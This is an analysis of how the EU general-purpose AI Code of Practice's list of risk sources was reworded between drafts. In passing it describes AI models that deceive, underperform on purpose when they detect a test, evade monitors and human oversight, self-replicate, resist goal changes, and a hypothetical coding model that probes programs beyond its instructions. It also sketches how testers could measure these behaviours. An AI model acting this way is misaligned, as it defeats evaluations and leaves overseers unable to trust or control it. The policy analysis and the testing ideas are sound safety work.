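# How the list of risk sources changed across the drafts of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

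## Why does the EU Code list sources of risk, and who wrote it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The final text, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. An appendix to the safety and security chapter lists what can make a powerful model a source of large-scale harm: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and the conditions in which companies release it and people use it. The drafters published three earlier versions of the Code, and the list changed before the final version.

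Companies may decline to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act still bind them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing does give companies a detailed way to comply, since according to the European Commission (2025), providers can rely on the chapter to meet the Act's obligations on systemic risk, a legal term for certain large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

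Few companies need that route. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class created by Article 51 of the Act. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, all since superseded. In a statement among ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting (the chairs) explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that a computing threshold that suited a handful of models when the Act passed may soon stop working. They had already written in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a larger number could force significant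 changes, such as a tiered system aimed at the riskiest models. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What the AI Act asks for

The Code covers sources of risk because the Act does. Article 55(1) obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources". Article 56, on codes of practice, then makes the identification of the type and nature of those risks part of the Code's content, again with their sources, "where appropriate". Recital 116 adds the expectation that the Code will help to establish a "risk taxonomy", meaning an ordered classification of the risks and where they come from. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts and regulators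 use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

So the duty to deal with sources of risk is binding law, but the Code's drafters decided which sources to list. The words "where appropriate" gave them considerable discretion. The AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had doubts about how much of the taxonomy belonged in the Code and recorded them in a box in the second draft.

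The list has to serve the Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the company that trains the model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A model that gives one user bad advice would not normally meet these conditions, but a flaw that passes from one model into thousands of products might.

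Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The threshold rises as the best models improve, so no fixed list of capabilities can stay current for long. This is one good reason to call the taxonomy non-exhaustive, as the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already did.

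Taken alone, the definition points towards a list of capabilities and nothing else. Recital 110 is where the legislators went wider. They wrote there that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach, and can arise at any point in its lifecycle. Then they set out what influences such risks:

- conditions of misuse;
- the model's reliability, fairness and security;
- its level of autonomy;
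- its access to tools;
- novel or combined modalities, meaning kinds of input and output such as text, images or sound;
- release and distribution strategies;
- the potential to remove guardrails, the restrictions that a provider builds in to stop harmful use.

The recital leaves the list open by referring to other factors. It then lists concerns that international work on AI had already raised, including loss of control, weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, in a passage that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, later cited against the chairs. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the third draft's selected risks included none of these three.

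The chairs evidently started from this recital. The first draft lists access to tools, novel and combined modalities, release and distribution strategies, and the potential to remove guardrails as sources of risk, in nearly the same words as the recital. It puts autonomy among the capabilities, next to self-replication and the ability to train other models. Reliability and security became "Lack of reliability and security", and fairness seems to have become "Bias". The chairs did not say where each entry came from, so these links are inferred from the wording, but they did write that the provisions of the Act had "principally guided" them.

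The drafters also added long-horizon planning, situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and technology readiness, which have no obvious counterpart in recital 110. They also chose to divide the sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances. The legislators had listed autonomy, tools, modalities and release strategies together in one sentence, without using the words "propensity" or "affordance". Most of the later arguments about where an entry belongs follow from the drafters' division.

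### Telling a risk from its source

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A source of risk is something that helps cause the harm. In both 2024 drafts, the chairs described sources as "elements", such as events, components, or actors and their intentions, that "alone or in combination give rise to risks". Their examples were model theft and widespread cyber vulnerabilities. In the glossary of the final Code, Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk source as a factor that, alone or with other factors, "might give rise to systemic risk". The word "might" is an improvement because it makes clear that finding one of these factors in a model gives a provider a reason to look further but does not establish that the model is dangerous.

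Suppose a software company uses a coding model to review its own programs. The model can find flaws that an attacker could exploit. That is a capability, something the model can do whether or not it ever does it. The model also tends to exceed its instructions. When an engineer asks for a report on one program, the model sometimes starts probing others that nobody mentioned. That is a propensity, an inclination to behave in a certain way. The company has also connected the model to the internet. That connection is an affordance, a term from psychology for what an environment allows someone in it to do.

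None of these is the risk. The risk is that the model, or somebody using it, attacks a large number of computer systems at once, and the provider has to estimate how probable that is and how bad it would be. Removing one source at a time shows how they work together:

- Without the internet connection, the model may still probe programs that it should leave alone, but it does so inside the company's own network. The harm is local unless a person carries the findings out.
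- Without the tendency to exceed instructions, the model does only what its user asks. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a criminal with access can supply the intention. Capability and connection are then enough.
- Without the ability to find flaws, what remains is a meddlesome model with a web browser. It may cause other trouble, though hardly a large-scale cyber-attack.

Each kind of source calls for different evidence. To measure the coding model's capability, testers give it hard tasks and help it do its best, and one clear success is informative. A propensity shows only across many runs in which the model could have acted otherwise, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. The affordance needs hardly any testing, because the company can look up whether the internet connection exists. It is also usually the easiest to change, because an administrator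 can cut off internet access in an afternoon, while changing a model's capabilities or propensities generally requires further training.

Capabilities raise a further difficulty because the same ones are often both useful and harmful. A model that finds flaws for an attacker finds them equally well for an engineer who wants to repair them. The chairs noted in the first draft that many of the listed capabilities are "also important for beneficial uses". Propensities such as discriminatory bias have no beneficial use, and a provider would want less of them in any product.

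The categories are harder to separate than the example suggests. Knowing how to operate a web browser is a capability and having one to operate is an affordance, yet people loosely call both "tool use". Deception can be an ability or a habit, and the first draft lists it as both. The distinctions depend heavily on definitions, but the drafters gave few. They did not define capabilities beyond saying that these may cause systemic risk. They first described propensities only as "model characteristics beyond capabilities", which is broad enough to include a model's size. The chairs added the phrase about inclinations and tendencies in the second draft, and it remained in the final text. Affordances were "factors beyond model capabilities and propensities", namely inputs, configurations and contextual elements. The final Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "including", but not capability,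 propensity or affordance.

In both 2024 drafts, the chairs wrote that capabilities and propensities "may cause" systemic risk, whereas affordances and context "may influence" it. On that view, the risk comes from the coding model's skill and habits, and the internet connection makes it greater or smaller. The example partly supports this distinction, since the same connection makes little difference to a weak model. But the connection may determine whether a skilled model can harm anyone outside the building.

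### Who drafted the Code, and when

The AI Office organised the process and selected thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts. It chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter, and also considered gender and geographic balance. In the second draft, the chairs described the AI Office's role as "organisational support and legal advice".

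The chairs divided the work among four working groups. Working Group 1, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered systemic risk. Working Group 2, chaired by Matthias Samwald with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, handled risk assessment; the first draft called it "Risk identification and assessment for systemic risk". Working Group 3, under Yoshua Bengio, handled technical mitigation, and Working Group 4, under Marietje Schaake, handled governance. A taxonomy of risks and their sources fits best with Working Group 2's topic, but the final safety and security chapter lists all nine chairs and vice-chairs of the systemic-risk groups, so it would be wrong to credit the list to Samwald alone.

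Around 1,000 stakeholders also took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), including representatives of EU member states and observers from Europe and elsewhere. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Registered participants and observers of the Code's plenary commented on the drafts in writing through surveys, which were open to many organisations but not to everyone.

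The timetable was tight. An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and the chairs began work in October. They published the first draft on 14 November 2024, as Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms, and gave participants two weeks to comment. The survey on that draft received 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for comments. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond to it and sent 336 submissions, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The chairs had aimed to finish the final text by 2 May, but it appeared on 10 July, nearly ten weeks late.

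These numbers count responses on the whole Code, including copyright and transparency, so the 354 submissions on the first draft did not necessarily all discuss sources of systemic risk. In the second draft, the chairs cautioned that they might not yet have reached passages that were unchanged, and that changes made in response to comments might not last. If an entry stayed the same from November to December 2024, readers can therefore infer little about whether the drafters were content with it.

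### The headings

The list of risk sources moved as the drafters reorganised the Code. It was Measure 6.3 in the first draft, section 3.4 in the second, and Appendix 1.3 to the safety and security chapter in the final Code. For the third draft, the chairs separated the short commitments from the detailed measures and put the measures in their own documents. Under that draft's commitment on risk analysis, providers still take account of "model affordances" and the context in which people may use the model.

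The two 2024 drafts and the final Code list capabilities, propensities and affordances in the same order. The second draft drops the word "dangerous", and in it the chairs clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. The words after "Model affordances and" differ in all three texts.

| Text | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Dangerous model capabilities | Dangerous model propensities | Model affordances and socio-technical context |
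| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Model capabilities | Model propensities | Model affordances and deployment context |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | Model capabilities | Model propensities | Model affordances and other systemic risk sources |

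## Why was "dangerous" dropped from the headings?

The chairs removed "dangerous" from the headings on capabilities and propensities in the five weeks between the first and second drafts. The plain headings were nearly seven months old when the final Code appeared. The chairs never explained the deletion itself, but they wrote in a note on the same part of the text that capabilities are not risks in themselves. That may well be why they dropped the word, and it is a good reason for capabilities but a much weaker one for propensities.

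### How the first draft used the word

Measure 6 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the taxonomy that signatories would draw from when they assess and mitigate systemic risks. It begins with types of risk, such as cyber offence and large-scale discrimination. It then covers the nature of the risks, such as whether somebody intends the harm and how quickly it arrives. The last part, Measure 6.3, covers the sources of risk and is the only part of the taxonomy that uses the word "dangerous".

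Measure 6.3.1, "Dangerous model capabilities", opens with "These are model capabilities that may cause systemic risk." The chairs then add that many of these capabilities also matter for beneficial uses. Measure 6.3.2, "Dangerous model propensities", opens with "These are model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk", but has no caveat about benefits. The chairs said only that affordances "may influence" the risk, and the heading on affordances never included "dangerous". The word therefore seems to have been shorthand for "may cause systemic risk".

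The word "dangerous" also appeared in two duties in the first draft. Sub-Measure 9.2 would have required signatories to identify "potentially dangerous model capabilities, propensities, and other sources of risk" that might lead to harm, and to choose an indicator to track each one. Sub-Measure 9.3 would have required them to sort dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", with at least one tier marking where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards.

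Signatories would match their safety and security measures to those tiers and bring in independent experts, especially when a model reached a high tier. They would also set out in advance the conditions under which they would stop developing a model, withdraw it or delete it. Identifying a capability as dangerous was therefore an early step in a process that could end with a signatory losing its product.

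Rating capabilities by severity was awkward, however, because under the AI Act severity is a property of a harm, not of a capability. In a box of open questions below Sub-Measure 9.3, the chairs asked whether "severity" could cause confusion with the Act's definition of risk. It could, because a reader might mistake a top-tier capability for a harm that was already likely.

The same draft also implies the opposite, that a model can have a high-impact capability without the risk materialising. In the introduction to the rules for systemic-risk models, the chairs wrote that a provider has less need of comprehensive measures if its new model will probably show the same high-impact capabilities as models that have already been deployed safely. The December 2024 headings, without "dangerous", fit better with this view, which the chairs already accepted.

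### What the chairs changed in December 2024

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped "dangerous" from both headings but kept the claim the word had summarised, that both groups "may cause" systemic risk. It also lengthened the caveat about beneficial uses, adding that a model's having these capabilities "does not necessarily mean that the model poses systemic risk".

The chairs came closest to giving a reason in a box after Commitment 3, the commitment on the taxonomy. There they report having "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves", and add that providers should consider them in risk analysis. This clarification is most likely the longer caveat, which begins "It is important to clarify" and makes almost the same point. The box does not mention the headings or the word "dangerous", and the main change it lists is the inclusion of the considerations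 that the chairs had used to build the taxonomy. It is still reasonable to infer that the deletion is connected to the new caveat, because a heading that called every listed capability dangerous would have fit poorly with it.

Other edits in the second draft point the same way:

- In November, the entry on cyber offence gave "vulnerability discovery or exploitation" as examples of offensive capabilities and stopped there. In December, the chairs added that the capabilities in question "could enable large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which ties the ability to a harm.
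- The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gained a note protecting legitimate scientific research and beneficial applications.
- Automated AI research, which the first draft treats as a type of systemic risk, became a capability. It also remained as an example under the risk of losing human oversight.

### What happened to the caveat about beneficial uses

The chairs included the caveat from the start, and for five weeks the words "dangerous" and "beneficial" appeared two lines apart. The chairs therefore cannot have added the caveat to make up for the harsher heading or to replace it.

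The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* keeps both halves of the caveat about beneficial uses under the list of capabilities, but the chairs labelled them "Potential material for future Recital". They said they planned to move all such material, revised as necessary, to the front of the chapter in the next version. In the same draft, the entry on weapons no longer includes the note protecting scientific research. In the final Code, the appendix on risk sources has no caveat about beneficial uses.

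Losing the caveat matters less than it might seem, because the word "might" in the final glossary's definition of a risk source has much the same effect as the caveat's second half. The first half, about benefits, never excused a provider from anything, so a provider with a useful but worrying capability still had to analyse it. Benefits were considered later, when the provider decided what to do with the model. Under Sub-Measure 14.2 of the first draft, a cost-benefit analysis could justify continuing with a model that the provider would otherwise have had to stop. In the second draft, the chairs only encouraged providers to consider potential benefits when justifying a deployment.

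### Does the argument hold for capabilities?

The chairs made their point about capabilities in one sentence. Spelled out, the argument for the new heading goes roughly like this:

1. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
2. A capability does not settle either of these. Both also depend on who uses the model, what safeguards the provider has built and how well the potential victims can defend themselves.
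3. A capability is therefore not a risk in itself.
4. It can still make a harm more probable or more severe, so a provider has to consider it when analysing risks.
5. The word "dangerous" in a heading passes judgement on everything in the list before the provider has done that analysis.
6. The heading should therefore name the capabilities without judging them.

The first step is the Act's definition. The chairs' caveat implies the second step, and the chairs state the third and fourth. The last two are a reconstruction, because the chairs did not write down what was wrong with "dangerous".

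Automated vulnerability discovery, which means finding security flaws in software without human help, is a good test. Suppose a model can find a hundred serious flaws in a program that thousands of companies use. In one case, the provider first gives the model only to the program's maintainers, who repair ninety of the flaws and send out an update before anyone else has access. In another, the provider releases the model to everybody on the same day, and criminals and maintainers start looking at the same time. The capability is the same in both cases, but the expected damage is lower in the first, where the program may well end up safer than it was before the model existed.

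The second step therefore holds. The outcome depends on who gets access first, how quickly repairs are made, and whether users install the update. A provider that looked only at the capability would have to give both releases the same assessment, which would be wrong.

The example also shows the argument's limits, because staged release works only while the provider controls the model. If someone steals the model, or the provider publishes it for download, the head start is lost. The argument also weakens as a capability grows, because there are fewer circumstances in which the capability is harmless. In their work on the third draft, the chairs showed companies how they might define an unacceptable level of risk, using the example of a model that can "completely automate cyberattacks" on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. This definition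 describes a capability and does not mention who has access or what they intend. The chairs added that a company should not reach this level without very strong security, of a standard that did not yet exist. They cautioned that the example illustrated structure only and did not imply endorsement. Even so, it suggests that a provider can learn a good deal about risk from a model's capabilities.

The chairs were right to claim in their caveat only that "many" of the capabilities have beneficial uses. Finding flaws, planning and learning new tasks are plainly useful, but the list also includes capabilities for acquiring or proliferating weapons. The benefit there lies mostly in related work that draws on the same knowledge, such as research on vaccines or detection.

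The fifth step is the weakest. In ordinary English, "dangerous" means able to cause harm, and people apply it to many things they value and use. EU law on industrial accidents uses "dangerous substances" for chemicals that factories handle every day, and nobody takes this to mean that an accident is under way or that the chemicals are worthless. In that sense, "Dangerous model capabilities" was an accurate heading for capabilities that may cause systemic risk. The chairs' argument shows that a capability is not a risk, but this does not rule out calling it dangerous.

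There is still a case for dropping "dangerous". The list has to apply to every model in its scope, and the same entry will be a serious concern in one model and trivial in another. For example, a model that plans a week ahead for a travel agency has some degree of "long-horizon planning". Calling that dangerous would be unreasonable, and a company could fairly complain if a regulator did so.

### Propensities are harder to call neutral

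The explanation after Commitment 3 covers only capabilities. The chairs also removed "dangerous" from the heading on propensities, but gave no reason for doing so.

Part of the argument also applies to propensities, which in one sense are not risks in themselves. A tendency to deceive is not a combination of probability and severity either, and a weak model that lies to its users may never cause harm on the scale the Act requires for a systemic risk.

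The point about beneficial uses applies little, if at all, to the propensities. An engineer may want a model that can recognise deceptive text, write a convincing villain or bluff at poker, but these are abilities that a user calls on. Hardly anyone wants a model that is inclined to mislead the people it works for. The third draft's glossary makes this propensity sound worse still, since it defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others and gives the example of a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The chairs seem to have seen the difference, because they did not add a caveat about beneficial uses to the propensities in any of the three drafts.

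Here, the old heading was instead too strong for some entries. A tendency to "hallucinate" (present invented information as fact) is a nuisance in a chatbot that suggests recipes but could be lethal in one that advises doctors. The harm from a lack of reliability also depends on how the model is used. "Dangerous" suits a tendency to deceive better than it suits either of these, and a neutral heading can cover all three.

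The chairs most likely dropped "dangerous" from the propensities heading for consistency, to match "Model capabilities" and the affordances heading, which had never included the word. If so, their point about capabilities explains only the change to the capabilities heading. They could have kept "Dangerous model propensities" without contradicting anything in the box.

"Harmful" later partly replaced "dangerous", but in individual entries rather than in the headings. In the third draft, the tendency to deceive became a "Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", with manipulation and deception as the examples. Resistance to goal modification, meaning a model's resistance to having its goals changed, became "harmful resistance". The adjective is useful there because some resistance is desirable, as when a stranger tries to turn a model into a tool for fraud. The final Code keeps "harmful"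 in both entries. The third draft's list of capabilities does not use the word. For manipulation, the capability is to manipulate, persuade or deceive, the propensity is to do so in harmful ways, and the corresponding systemic risk is "harmful manipulation". This scheme places the harm in the use and the result, which is close to what the chairs had argued in December.

### Hugging Face's objection

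Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, took part in the drafting and objected to the taxonomy in the first draft. In *EU AI Act*, a post of 12 December 2024, the company argues that three of the six types of systemic risk assume malicious users who exploit properties "sometimes described as 'dangerous' (rather than 'high-impact') capabilities". It names two of them, weapons and large-scale persuasion. The third is probably cyber offence, although the post also discusses that separately as one of the better-grounded categories.

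Hugging Face's complaint is about the types of risk in Measure 6.1, and its post does not discuss the headings in Measure 6.3. But the post's wording points to a problem with "dangerous" that the chairs did not mention in their explanation.

"High-impact capabilities" is the Act's term, and it covers anything that the most advanced models do well, whether or not an attacker would want it. Hugging Face gives two examples: systems that companies market as able to write secure code for critical systems, and systems that can supposedly summarise a person's history and legal situation well enough to assign unemployment benefits. Neither ability would appear on a list of dangerous ones, but a model that does either job badly in thousands of places at once could cause very large damage without any malicious user. The company compares this with the global computer outage caused by a failure at CrowdStrike,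 a security firm. It thinks immature or inappropriate commercial deployment is probably the main way that general-purpose AI will cause systemic harm, and complains that the taxonomy omits it almost entirely.

The chairs and Hugging Face had different objections to "dangerous". The chairs were presumably concerned that the word could make useful capabilities look like risks. Hugging Face argued that it directs attention to frightening capabilities and away from ordinary ones that fail. Removing the word does not address Hugging Face's objection, because companies still work from the same entries. The chairs partly addressed it elsewhere in the second draft, where the additional risks for consideration include harm from model malfunction and "single points of failures" where whole systems rely on a few models. They did not add an entry to the capabilities list for work that a model appears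 to do well but does badly.

Hugging Face also suggested grouping risks by how the harm comes about. One group is abuse that AI makes possible on a much larger scale, such as hackers sifting through terabytes of data for vulnerabilities and leaked secrets. For this group, it recommended testing a model's performance on legitimate and hostile tasks together, so that developers can see the trade-off. For vulnerability discovery, such tests would be more informative than either heading, "dangerous" or "model capabilities", because a company would learn how much defensive value it gave up by restricting the model.

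Parts of the post deserve less weight. Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models, and it says it wants rules that smaller and open developers can manage. It described chemical and biological risks as remote in late 2024, when it was judging the models of that time. It also suspected that the drafters had taken their categories from the safety policies of a few large developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the first draft was based on a public consultation and a dedicated workshop with model providers. This makes the suspicion reasonable but does not confirm it.

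### What the timing shows

Hugging Face wrote that automated AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at best be a risk factor for other risks. Seven days later, the chairs published a draft that moved automated AI research to the list of capabilities, with a similarly worded note that capabilities are not risks "in themselves".

The dates show that Hugging Face could have influenced the change. Its post was based on a response it had already submitted, and comments on the first draft were due on 28 November. If the company met the deadline, the chairs had its response for three weeks before they published the second draft. The post itself appeared only one week before publication, at the end of the drafting.

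The similarities between Hugging Face's post and the chairs' edits do not show that the company prompted the removal of "dangerous". Hugging Face describes the post as a summary of its comments and a further elaboration on systemic risks, so the sentences closest to the edits may not have been in its submission. Other respondents could have made the same point, which is standard in risk management, and the chairs do not name any respondent in their note. Hugging Face had not asked for this small change, and it would be odd to credit the company with it when the chairs did not follow most of its advice on larger ones. Weapons, manipulation and loss of control (now "loss of human oversight") all stayed among the risks that every signatory had to assess.

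### Where the word survived

The chairs dropped "dangerous" from the taxonomy in December 2024 but kept using the word elsewhere. In the third draft, they explain that they have narrowed a forecasting duty so that companies need only predict "dangerous capabilities related to systemic risk tiers", but the measure itself refers to "specific model capabilities". It looks as though the chairs still thought of these capabilities as dangerous but had become careful about using the word in the commitments.

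The drafters were less careful to avoid the near-synonym "hazardous", which appears in Measure II.4.6 of the same draft. The measure covers elicitation, the techniques testers use to bring out everything a model can do. These techniques can make a model more capable or worse behaved during the test. If they improve its "hazardous capabilities" or increase its "hazardous propensities", the company has to strengthen its security to match.

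| Text | Word | Where it describes capabilities or propensities |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "dangerous" | The headings of Measures 6.3.1 and 6.3.2; the duties in Sub-Measures 9.2 and 9.3 |
| Second draft | none | No such word in the lists of capabilities and propensities or in the commitments on risk analysis and evaluation |
| Third draft | "dangerous" | The chairs' note on forecasting |
| Third draft | "hazardous" | Measure II.4.6, on elicitation |
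| Third draft | "harmful" | Two entries in the list of propensities |
| Final Code | "harmful" | The same two entries |

The measure on elicitation needs an adjective such as "dangerous" because testers may improve a model's French along with its ability to design a toxin, and only the toxin skill calls for stronger security. A heading above a list doesn't need one, because the drafters already chose the items when they wrote the list.

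The old term is still in ordinary use outside the Code. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, applies it to tests for cyber and weapons capabilities. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the final Code's requirements on elicitation with the practice of eight AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company can therefore run what its staff call a dangerous capability evaluation and use the results to meet a commitment that refers only to model evaluations.

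### Did any duty change?

Dropping "dangerous" from the headings did not change signatories' duties. If the word were restored above both lists in the second draft, they would still have the same entries to consider, for the same purpose, and would have to give the AI Office the same reports.

The duties that had also used the word "dangerous" changed more substantially in the same five weeks. Under the first draft, companies would sort dangerous capabilities and propensities into tiers of severity. Under Measure 4.2 of the second draft, they define tiers for each systemic risk. They may still describe a tier by what the model can do, but they may also use harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a combination of these.

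This could matter for the two releases of the flaw-finding model. Under the first draft, the provider would have given both releases the same capability rating and treated the release strategy as a separate source of risk with its own tier. Under the second draft, a provider that defined its tiers by expected harm could put the staged release in a lower tier than the open one, and so justify lighter safeguards for it. A provider could still use a simple capability threshold instead.

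The rewritten tiers apply the chairs' distinction between a capability and a risk. But the chairs could have rewritten them and still left "Dangerous model capabilities" at the top of the list, or changed that heading without rewriting the tiers.

Even so, the framing may have had some practical effect. Under the first draft, companies would have done the sorting as part of a safety framework that they also committed to make available. Few legal departments would want "dangerous" applied to their own product in such a document, and some might have pressed staff to identify fewer capabilities. The chairs did not give this as a reason for dropping the word, but they raised a similar worry elsewhere in the second draft. When they removed a rule that companies' reports to the AI Office must match the ones used internally, one problem they cited was that legal departments might start to require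 strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

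## Which capabilities and propensities were added, split or reworded?

The chairs rewrote the entries much more heavily than the headings. The list of capabilities had six entries in November 2024, seven in December, thirteen in March 2025 and fourteen in the final Code. The list of propensities had seven entries in November, nine in December and March, and ten in the final Code.

Most of the growth in the list of capabilities came with the third draft. The chairs' note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says only that they refined the section on sources and added descriptions and examples for clarification. It does not mention that four entries had no counterpart in the earlier list. Their note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* discusses capabilities in general but no single entry, and the final Code has no notes on changes. The chairs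 published no reason for nearly all the changes to individual entries, so readers have to infer the reasons from the wording.

### How seven capabilities became fourteen

The table shortens the entries and gives each idea its own row. "CBRN" is the Code's abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Brackets show where the chairs put an idea when it was not on the list of capabilities.

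| Idea | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Cyber-offensive capabilities, in one entry with weapons | Same | Offensive cyber capabilities, in their own entry | Same |
| Weapons | CBRN; weapon acquisition or proliferation | CBRN; "other weapon" acquisition or proliferation | CBRN; "other such weapon" acquisition or proliferation | Same |
| Fundamental rights | – | – | – | Capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement |
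| Influence over people | Persuasion, manipulation, deception | Persuasion, manipulation | Manipulate, persuade or deceive | Same |
| Autonomy | Autonomy, in one entry with learning and scalability | Same | Autonomy, in its own entry | Operate autonomously |
| Learning | Adaptability to learn new tasks | Same | Adaptively learn new tasks, in its own entry | Same |
| Planning | Long-horizon planning, forecasting, strategising | Same | Same | Same |
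| Self-knowledge | Situational awareness | Self-reasoning, including self-modification | Self-reasoning, including knowing about an evaluation | Same |
| Escaping oversight | – | (example under a risk) | Evade human oversight | Same |
| Self-replication | Self-replication, self-improvement, training other models | Same, plus developing itself or other models | Self-replicate, self-improve, modify own implementation environment | Same |
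| AI research | (type of risk) | Automated AI research and development | Same | Automate AI research and development |
| Modalities | (affordance) | (affordance) | Process multiple modalities | Same |
| Tools | (affordance) | (affordance) | Use tools, including "computer use" | Same, with hardware added |
| Physical systems | – | (affordance) | Control physical systems | Same |
| Number of entries | 6 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

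The final list has fourteen entries, twice as many as the second draft's list in December. Three of the seven added entries come from rearranging existing material. The chairs turned the original seven entries into nine by separating cyber-attacks from weapons and autonomy from learning, and they moved modalities over from the affordances. The other four are new to the list: evading human oversight, using tools, controlling physical systems and infringing fundamental rights.

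Splitting an entry probably did not change what a competent tester would do, since cyber-attacks and biological weapons need different tests anyway. A cyber test might have the model attack a practice network, while a weapons test needs specialists and sometimes substitute questions, because the real material is classified. But a provider that had tested only for cyber skills could have made a weak claim to have considered the combined entry. With two entries, anyone who reads the provider's report can easily see that the weapons test is missing.

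Similarly, a model can be able to work autonomously without being able to learn new tasks. It may work unsupervised for hours on familiar bookkeeping and still fail to learn a new accounting system. In July, the chairs also changed "Autonomy" to "capabilities to operate autonomously", which makes it clearer that the entry covers what the model can do without supervision. They list how much freedom its operators give it separately, among the affordances.

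Some small edits change the scope of an entry. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covers "weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" without specifying which weapons. The December wording, "other weapon", is about as broad, but the March wording, "other such weapon", seems to limit the entry to weapons comparable to chemical or nuclear ones. On that reading, the entry no longer covers a model that helps someone buy rifles. The chairs did not say whether they intended this.

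The chairs also moved ideas between entries. In December, they replaced "situational awareness" with "self-reasoning", which they described as the ability to reason about and modify the environment, including the model's own implementation. Understanding one's situation and changing it are different skills, and the part about self-modification overlapped with the entry on self-improvement. In March, the chairs grouped modification with self-replication and self-improvement, and limited self-reasoning to what a model can work out about itself and its surroundings.

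### Oversight and evaluation

The March description of self-reasoning includes a model's ability to know whether someone is evaluating it. The November draft's term "situational awareness" could have covered this ability, but the December wording did not mention it.

The ability to tell a test from ordinary work appears only as an example in brackets, yet it affects the evidence for every other item on both lists. If a model has this ability, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. A provider could measure the ability by mixing records of past tests with records of real use and seeing how often the model tells them apart. A high score would not show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so the provider would have to check that separately, for example by making the same request in an obvious test and in a realistic setting.

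A model that recognises a test might still lack the skill to evade the people and software monitoring it. Testers could tell the model to complete a side task unnoticed and count how often the monitors catch it. This measures ability rather than propensity, because the model is following an order and might not do the same unprompted.

In December, the chairs mentioned evading oversight only as an example of model behaviour, under the risk they then called "loss of human oversight". They made it a capability in March. In the final glossary, published in July, Samwald and colleagues also list techniques for measuring or reducing this capability among the ways to show "internal validity", meaning that test results are accurate in the test setting. The third draft's examples of internal validity include no such techniques. A provider therefore has a reason to measure the capability even when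 studying the risk of a biological attack, since a model that can evade its monitors might also hide what it knows about pathogens.

### Tools, physical systems and fundamental rights

The Code listed access to tools as an affordance from the first draft onwards. In March, the chairs kept that entry and added "Capability to use tools" as a separate source of risk, with "computer use" as the main example. A provider that sells its model without a web browser still has to consider how well the model would use one, because a customer may connect one later. The second draft had already included tool use among the techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, but there it was an aid to measuring other capabilities, such as hacking.

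The third draft described computer use as interacting with "other software components" and with interfaces. In July, the chairs changed this to interacting with hardware or software outside the model. A model that operates a camera or a laboratory instrument now counts as using a tool, which brings the entry close to the next one, "capabilities to control physical systems".

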